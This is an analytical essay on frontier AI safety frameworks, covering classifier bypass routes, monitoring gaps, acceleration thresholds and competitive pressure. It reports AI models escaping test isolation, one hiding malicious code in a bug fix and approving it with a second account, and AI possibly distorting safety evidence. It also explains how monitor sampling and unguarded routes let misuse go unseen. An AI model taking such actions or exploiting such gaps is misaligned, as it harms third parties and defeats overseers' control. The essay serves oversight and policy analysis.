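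California's lawyers give a similar explanation but use it against OpenAI. They argue in their complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. If OpenAI's security also fell short of its own High standard, the incident was partly an ordinary breach of the company's own rules.

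This explanation accounts for the flaws in the isolation better than for the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors but did not use them in these tests because it thought the greatest risks lay elsewhere. The lack of monitoring looks like a voided trigger, because an auditor reading the framework in early July could have questioned the security controls but would have struggled to show that the framework required OpenAI to monitor a research model during a test.

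The need for accurate tests does not justify the omission either. A filter that makes a model refuse hacking requests would hide the ability testers want to measure, but a monitor that intervenes only when a model leaves its test environment should barely affect a legitimately earned score.

OpenAI's retrospective results may overstate how well its monitors would perform on a new incident, because the company improved its monitoring methods during the investigation with this incident's behaviour in mind. An early alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the test continue.

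The new arrangements had a small test in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access despite two months of work on isolation. This time the monitors caught it, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. One incident cannot show how reliable the monitors are, but it suggests that better isolation alone would not have been enough. The April 2025 framework still does not clearly require monitoring of a High model during tests.

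## What if a model is reached by a route the safeguards do not cover?

A developer's strongest protections against misuse are mostly outside the model, on the routes people use to reach it. Anthropic, for example, guards against biological weapons largely with blocking classifiers. These are separate AI systems that check conversations and stop those that turn to dangerous biology, but they cover only the traffic that passes through them.

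Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of that name. Fable 5 is on general release with broad classifier coverage, while Mythos 5 is available only to organisations that Anthropic invites. A capability threshold applies equally to both because it concerns what the weights can do, but the safeguards depend on the route users take to reach the model.

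A framework that requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold assumes that the company knows every route to the model. Suppose there are 20 routes, and classifiers stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests on 19 of them and none on the last. The average across routes is about 90 per cent (19 × 95 / 20), but an attacker who knows about the last route will succeed every time.

### The contractors' route

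Anthropic switched on its stricter biological protections in May 2025 because it had doubts about safety, without waiting for proof of danger. The trigger worked about as well as a trigger can. But when Anthropic described its safeguards in a document that month, it listed real-time classifiers and disclosed that some users would have access without them.

From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers to help train it. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", its term for people with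 basic technical training, the group described in the lower weapons threshold. An attacker could probably have gained access by taking a job as a red-teamer, who tries to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can fix them.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use, so the system in effect treated 50,000 outside workers as internal users. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught.

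Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check what people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

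This is fairly good evidence about the 62 and weaker evidence about the 378. Anthropic thinks an attacker would have used a red-teaming job as cover, yet staff read only a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, or about 8 per cent. If one of the 378 had been a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, there was a 92 per cent chance that the sample would miss it. If there had been ten such transcripts, the chance of missing all of them was about 43 per cent.

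Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take repeated sessions over weeks. Mowshowitz doubts that general argument, because a group might be stuck on only one or two problems and a single good answer could get it past them. His objection seems right for a skilled team, but the lower threshold mainly concerns amateurs. They would need help at nearly every stage, so Anthropic's reasoning fits them better.

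The gap also led Anthropic to revise a published rating. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, the company rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low". It now says the risk at that time was "low", and admits that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The review found no clear misuse, so the revision seems to reflect what the company had overlooked in its own systems. Anthropic concludes more broadly that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

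The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap. In the same month, an outside tip exposed a separate incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

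The misplaced flag was an ordinary bug, but it lasted eleven months because the company had not counted the contractors' platform among the places where misuse could happen. The current policy might not have included it either. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against harm through "usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights", and misuse of a contractor's rating tool arguably involves neither. The policy mentions contractors, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than products, only at the threshold for automated research. An auditor could have checked every product, found the classifiers running on all of them, and still missed the contractors' platform.

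### Routes that developers open on purpose

Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from its classifiers and relies on checking who they are, because some users, such as vaccine laboratories, need a model that will discuss pathogens.

An attacker may be able to hijack an honest user's agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker could get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One argument in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* is that anyone who could hijack agents reliably would already be using them to get free computing, and no significant scheme of that kind has come to light. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against hijacking by a terrorist group, which might need only a few successes and wouldn't care about profit.

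Outside evaluators, like a company's own testers, also work with some safeguards off. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of those runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this episode from three earlier incidents in which its models reached the internet because another evaluator's environment was misconfigured. In all four cases, the developer's normal cyber safeguards were absent by design, so the evaluator's own controls had to take their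 place.

Developers also let other organisations host their models. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. On a classified network, the developer may be unable to see how people use the model. Each additional host also creates another place where a copy can leak. The French company Mistral shared a model with one of its early customers, and an employee of that customer leaked it in January 2024. Anthropic expects its own exposure to grow as it adds computing providers whose security varies.

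Even an ordinary business customer can create a gap in monitoring by requiring the developer to keep no record of its conversations. An attacker can split the work into requests that each look harmless, and Anthropic has caught several real attacks only by comparing many requests. It is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a compromise the company has introduced, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The main difficulty will be connecting requests made weeks apart without keeping the conversations.

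A developer gives up the most control over a model by publishing its weights. It can't run its classifiers on other people's computers or recall copies they have downloaded, and safety training inside the model offers little protection. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. To account for this, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before it published the model's weights in August 2025. It concluded that even this version fell short of its High level. This is the right kind of test for published weights, but the conclusion has to hold up against every better training method invented later.

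### Copies that leave without permission

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without classifiers, account checks or logs. Anthropic designed its current security to stop criminal gangs, activists and corporate spies. The company does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states with chains of previously unknown software flaws, and believes no frontier developer can. Its August report lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Six of these controls have secret caveats, and readers can't tell which six.

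Anthropic also expects stealing Claude's weights to become more tempting as tighter identity checks and better defences against copying make it harder to get unfiltered answers from the model. Mowshowitz objects that the company still uses the same level of security even though it now has Model 2, a stronger unreleased model.

Distillation gives an attacker an imitation of the model that may have the same dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Mowshowitz thinks biological misuse was unlikely in the stolen-key incident and would worry far more about distillation.

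To make Claude's transcripts less useful for training other models, Anthropic summarises the model's private reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase many of the visible notes Claude writes between uses of its tools. When Anthropic trained models on the altered transcripts, the benefit fell clearly for coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust". As of mid-July 2026 the full set covered only Fable 5, and a bug had weakened it on one of the ways to access that model for a few days after launch.

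Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases, from hacking to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, the most capable group, and in that case someone tried to copy the model through illicit distillation. The report covers only selected cases, so it doesn't show how common distillation is.

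Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers these routes unevenly:

| Route | What the policy provides | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Products and programming interface | Classifiers, red-teaming and rewards for finding weaknesses | Company plan |
| Trusted users | Access controls for people exempt from classifiers | Company plan |
| Contractors and internal tools | Limits and monitoring, at the automated-research threshold | Industry-wide recommendation |
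| Hosted copies | An officer reviews major deployment contracts | Governance commitment |
| Stolen weights | Existing security controls; security against most state hacking at the higher thresholds | Company plan for the first; recommendation for the second |
| Distillation | Nothing specific in the table of thresholds | None |
| Published weights | Nothing specific in the table of thresholds | None |

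The Meta and OpenAI frameworks have stronger safeguards for publication. Meta bans the release of models at its high risk level, and OpenAI applies tougher tests to models with published weights. To guard against theft, OpenAI requires security controls at High, while Google DeepMind only recommends its security levels and Anthropic only recommends its more demanding ones.

### Why the gaps stay hidden

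A missing safeguard can look like a working one. If a classifier reports no dangerous requests on some route, it may be that nobody made any, or that the classifier wasn't running. On the contractors' platforms, the flag that stopped the blocking also removed the records that might have shown Anthropic which was true. Theft can be just as hard to notice, because the owner still has the original, and distillation may look like heavy use by a paying customer.

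Anthropic's policy commits it to maintain the safeguards described in its risk reports or disclose noteworthy deviations. Its August account of the contractor gap is the kind of disclosure this calls for, but a company can disclose only the deviations it has found. Red-teaming and bug bounties don't help much to find such gaps if participants attack only the routes where the classifiers are running. Mowshowitz suspects there is a good chance that people who claim to have got around Anthropic's classifiers used a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than finding a trick to get through them.

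### An inventory of routes

One remedy is for the developer to list every route to each model, along with who can use the route, which safeguards run on it, how much of its traffic they cover and who is responsible for them. Anthropic's risk reports must describe the safeguards for each model they cover, but a model can have working classifiers on its main products and none on a contractor's platform. Listing safeguards by route would reveal that gap.

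Computer security offers a precedent. In December 2021, news broke of a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge range of software. Many organisations didn't know where they were using it, and one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. An inventory of their software components would have shown them where to look, though it could not have prevented the flaw.

The entry for coverage should be a percentage, because a tick can hide how little traffic a safeguard checks. Anthropic's offline monitors check only 0.2 per cent of some internal traffic, and the security blog reports that the cyber incidents behind the company's higher misalignment rating all occurred in that category. If a monitor samples requests independently at that rate, there is only an 18 per cent chance that it checks any of the requests in a 100-request attack.

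Developers also need to test the entries. Every day, they could send along each route a harmless request that the classifier should block, and raise an alarm if it gets through. Exemptions could expire unless somebody renews them. With a 90-day limit, the contractors' flag would have come up for review three times before April 2026.

People can list only the routes they know about. Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched for cases in which Claude had hacked real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, including a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then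 searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The wider search worked better because it depended less on anyone's beliefs about where the problem was. A developer could apply the same idea to its inventory by comparing the total text its models process with the amount the listed routes account for. If its servers handle 100 billion tokens in a day and the known routes account for 97 billion, it should find out where the other 3 billion came from. This works only on computers the developer can observe, so it won't reveal what people do with stolen weights, published weights or a distilled copy. Protections for those cases have to be in place before the copy leaves.

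A full inventory would also help attackers. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. That is reasonable, but someone outside the company then has to check the private version. Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap partly so that other developers would look for the same mistake. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

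## What if the danger lies in the pace of research and not in any one model?

All the safeguards described so far apply to individual models. A developer tests a model, judges how dangerous it is, secures access to it, and repeats the process for the next one. This works if each model is a modest step beyond the last and people have time to learn from each one before the next arrives.

AI-assisted research makes both conditions harder to meet. If one model helps researchers build a second sooner, and the second helps them build a third sooner still, new models can arrive faster than people can check them, even if no single model looks alarming in its tests. Much of the checking still takes as long as before. An outside reviewer needs weeks to read the evidence, and a legislature may need years to pass a law. Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research could make every other threat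 on its list "develop very quickly".

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes two ways to cross this threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, AI that did the same work for $4 million would presumably count.

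The second is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has actually seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than hiring or extra computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

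In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would make that gain 81-fold. Most of the increase would have to come from better algorithms. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold (81 / 3), which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. A simple economic model gives the two equal weight:

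research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the output with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a range of roughly four to nine times, and thinks the figure may now be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The same formula explains why Anthropic warns against confusing doubled progress with doubled productivity. If every researcher got twice as much done, research output would rise by about 41 per cent (√2), and overall progress in the policy's example would be only about 21 per cent faster. The threshold is therefore high, and AI could be doing a large share of a company's research well before the company crosses it. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.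 Anthropic accepts in the current policy that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible, but it hasn't added any.

Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since version 3 came out. In April 2026 it changed how it would decide whether a doubling had occurred, and described the update as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes to match its original intent. The July revision addressed what to do if AI is only preventing a slowdown. Suppose good ideas are running out, so that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI research tools keep it at the old rate. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two effects might go on cancelling each other out and the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement",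 in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

The July revision makes sense if the worry is research accelerating out of control. But a company in that position would still depend heavily on AI for its research, and its staff might struggle to follow or check the work. Anthropic would have to rely on its separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI to address that problem.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

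In August 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. Its position changed over the autumn, mostly in documents for investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator before a planned sale of shares, and amended it twice in just over two weeks. Zinner compared the three versions.

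| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Leading indicators suggest acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card (safety document) for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
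| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by future models and its overall rate of progress |

The second amendment also dropped a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. So Anthropic used a document for prospective investors to disclose one of the most important determinations any developer has made under a safety framework, perhaps partly because a misleading prospectus carries legal penalties.

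The change between the first two versions is direct evidence that the index can lag. In October, Anthropic described late detection as a possibility, and a week later it admitted that late detection had already happened.

Outsiders were slow to detect the change too. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's jump in ability to human effort but would not share details. Around that time, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell". METR's main analysis now dates the faster trend from October 2025, about thirteen months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Anthropic thought the speed-up in 2025 came mainly from causes other than AI. If so, the threshold did not apply at first, and only part of that gap is a failure of detection.

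Anthropic's definition included the words "or expect", which shortened the delay by letting the company act on a forecast. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement does not allow this for the pace of progress, because the fivefold acceleration it describes must already have lasted several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before its trigger was met.

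However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models it has in mind or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't pass them on because of Anthropic's redactions.

### How fast was Anthropic going?

From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined the company's internal benchmark scores and training metrics. METR published two documents on 5 November.

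METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Brinsa's commentary on both documents, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), mainly criticizes the gap between the public and private versions of the August report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

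Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by July. That is a defensible reading of the evidence, and 1.97 is literally "less than 2". But the gap is only 1.5 per cent, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. A public statement that reports only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on omits the most useful fact, that the company could not really tell whether the threshold had been crossed.

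The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a later period. Most of METR's team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

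METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that an experiment no longer took a day or two to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

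In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the economic model's tenfold figure and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The match is suggestive, but employees voted by clicking emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A better reason for caution is that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that the evidence is strongest for tasks with a clear question and a checkable answer, and weaker for tasks such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Clearer evidence may not come soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research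 are also getting harder to measure.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by steady progress with one jump at Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend. METR found it useful to date each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, because that is when it can start to affect the next one. A regulator who dated models from their public release would miss some altogether.

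Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Both companies could be right, since they may use their models or measure progress differently. Their differing results mean that one company's finding about pace can't replace a measurement at another.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for implementing the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR concluded that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The problem is worse for a trigger based on pace than for most others, because a good explanation of why research has sped up also shows other developers how to speed up their own. Embedded reviewers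 are probably the best available compromise, but the public has to trust them.

### How long can a change go unreported?

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Since July 2026, each report has had a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not guarantee complete information about anything later. A development on the day after the coverage date can therefore wait about a month for one report to come out without it, and then another six months for the next:

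longest wait = 6 months between reports + 1 month before publication = 7 months

At double the normal rate of progress, seven months bring as much change as fourteen months did before. At the policy's ninefold and 81-fold yearly rates, the growth in effective compute during the wait would be:

| Time between reports | Longest wait | Growth at the normal pace | Growth at the doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
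| 3 months | 4 months | 2.1× | 4.3× |
| 6 months | 7 months | 3.6× | 13× |

Over a seven-month wait, progress at the normal pace stays just under the fourfold rise that once required Anthropic to run a full round of tests, but progress at the doubled pace reaches more than three times that threshold. The old rule also adapted to faster progress, because a fourfold rise would come sooner, whereas the current schedule follows the calendar.

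Anthropic took the full 30 days allowed for its August report, which came out on 14 August and assessed the models the company had on 15 July. If the company takes the full six months again, a change on 16 July need not appear in a regular report until the middle of February 2027. METR's review of the July models came out in November, almost four months after 15 July.

Seven months is the worst case. Each newly released model gets a system card, and Anthropic must publish an extra analysis for some unusually risky models. These documents cover individual models, so a change in pace alone would not require one. In November the public learned of the change from the share filing, long before the next report was due.

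Anthropic introduced the coverage date to make its reports more thorough without having to add last-minute developments. That tradeoff is reasonable when research moves at a steady pace, and it resembles the company's 2024 decision to test less often but more carefully. If the pace doubled, however, Anthropic would have to publish every two and a half months to keep the longest wait down to the amount of progress that used to take seven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* was 186 pages long.

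AI could help write the reports faster. Anthropic's August report already includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. But Anthropic expects that past the automated-research threshold, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may also be good at hiding or distorting evidence. It therefore recommends that developers seriously consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence. Checking for this would take up some of the time saved by using AI.

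### What happens once the threshold is met

Anthropic's policy sets its most ambitious measures for the automated-research threshold. The company plans to pursue unconventional security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers and to assess its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Under an "eyes on everything" plan, it would log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The plan responds to another warning in the share filing, that the company "may lose visibility" into parts of its own research as Claude takes on more of the work.

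GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the obligation as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Those goals are not binding. More importantly, these measures would make fast research safer and easier to watch, but they would not slow it down to give reviewers or governments more time.

The November determination also makes it unclear when the policy requires outside review. Anthropic must obtain outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. The company now says it has met that threshold, but on the basis of future models. If no current model counts as highly capable, the next report might not require outside review, even though Anthropic has declared that the threshold for it has been met. METR's involvement suggests that the company would seek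 a review anyway. The policy should still make clear whether one is required, and Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications of its determination.

In a roadmap dated 19 October, EconoTimes reported, Anthropic acknowledged that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. It set a target of 15 January 2027 for publishing a framework on pace and promised an explanation if it decides not to publish one. It also planned to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support embedded outside evaluators. A limit on pace would have to cover work inside the company, because a pause in releases, like the one Anthropic announced on 30 November, does not stop research.

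### Many agents and one tested model

Danger can also come from the number of copies running at once. Testers usually measure what one model, or a small group of agents, can do with a fixed budget, but a developer can run thousands of copies for weeks. Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more computing power than members of the public do, and can therefore get much more out of the same models.

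Suppose an agent succeeds at a dangerous task 1 per cent of the time. If n agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, testers who run the task 20 times have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success. If 100 agents each try once, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent, and with 500 agents it is over 99 per cent. Repetition is most dangerous when success is easy to recognise, as when an attack on a computer either works or fails. Repetition helps much less if somebody has to pick the one good answer out of 500 plausible ones.

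Agents can also divide the work. One might search for weaknesses while others write code, check results or record what has failed, so the group can complete a project too long for any one of them to finish alone. A monitor that reviews each agent's work separately may see only harmless pieces.

These numbers sometimes overstate the danger. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent, and a task that is impossible for one copy may be impossible for all. Groups also lose time to coordination. Cotra points out that ten people working together produce less than ten times what one would alone, and the same may be true of agents. To find out how much a group adds, testers have to test groups at close to the scale the developer plans to use.

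Anthropic's policy covers part of this problem. The replacement test concerns the work of its whole research staff, which no single agent could do. Its risk reports must also cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Its weapons thresholds make no similar reference to scale, so a model tested as a single agent could fall below them even if many copies working together would reach them.

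## What if rivals, governments or owners take the decision out of the company's hands?

Even a trigger that fires on time, for the right model, helps only if the company is free to act on it and holding back makes people safer. A rival can make restraint pointless by releasing something just as dangerous. A government, a new owner or a court can stop the company from holding back.

### When a rival goes first

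Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area of capability if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

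Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to this step, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival without OpenAI announcing anything.

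The case for such clauses rests on marginal risk. If a terrorist can already download a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, a strict filter on ChatGPT will do little to stop him and will mostly hinder legitimate users such as biology students. Anthropic applies this argument to whole companies, arguing in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

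The trouble is that every company can make this argument at once. Suppose a group seeking a weapon has a 50 per cent chance of getting the help it needs from any one unguarded model, and that these chances are independent. With n such models available, the chance that at least one of them helps is:

1 − 0.5^n

Four unguarded models give the group a 93.8 per cent chance and five give it 96.9 per cent, so each of the five companies can correctly say that its model adds only about 3 percentage points. But if all five had perfect safeguards, the chance would be zero.

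OpenAI's condition on overall risk helps most at the start of such a slide. The first company to drop its safeguards adds 50 points and the second adds 25, both too large to call negligible. The fifth adds so little that its decision looks harmless, and OpenAI hasn't specified how large an increase counts as meaningful. The rule about staying more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful developer. If that developer blocks 40 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition by blocking 41 per cent.

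The trigger in Meta's 2025 framework depends on whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe. Once a rival releases a comparable model, Meta's model is no longer unique, so the trigger may never be met, and Meta doesn't need a separate clause about rivals. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that whether it adopts the recommended measures may depend on whether other developers do.

### The rival anyone can download

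Models with published weights are already testing these clauses. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, though Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have published weights too. In November 2026, according to The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good.

Amodei estimates that the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the gap is nine months and the Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model in January will be available without safeguards in October. A filter on the American model therefore protects against that ability for about nine months. That time is valuable if software companies use it to fix flaws or governments use it to prepare for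 a new biological threat.

This makes the marginal-risk argument fairly strong for old models and weak for new ones. By October, the American company could reasonably relax its filters on the January model. The argument would not justify relaxing them on its September model, which could do things no downloadable model could.

OpenAI's clause blurs this difference because it refers to a whole area of capability. In biology, the High level includes models that give a novice just enough help to qualify, as well as models that fall just short of Critical. A downloadable model at the bottom of that range should not justify weak safeguards on a model near the top. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this if OpenAI compares the two models' actual capabilities, not just their ratings.

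One advantage of downloadable models is that anybody can test them. OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm how well a closed rival guards a model that only the rival's staff can use.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's policy is nearly the opposite. An appendix describes when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. "Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated research.

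| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Matching or exceeding their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
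| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one cannot make a strong safety argument | No specific commitment | No |

The last row is not in the appendix. It describes what the other three leave out, and it is probably the most realistic case.

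Anthropic may already meet half of the test in the top row, since it declared in November, based on expected models, that it had crossed the automated-research threshold. But Amodei wrote the same month that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. The duty to delay is therefore weakest when rivals are closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

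Anthropic's procedure for going ahead on the grounds of low marginal risk is stricter than OpenAI's in some ways. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies its decision partly by comparison with rivals, it must set out that comparison in its risk report, explain how it affected the decision, and describe what it did to alert the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals already pose.

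All this would leave a good record of the decision. But Anthropic doesn't match OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it cites.

### When a government objects to a safeguard

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US defence department, including on classified networks, but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the military be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and set a deadline of 27 February.

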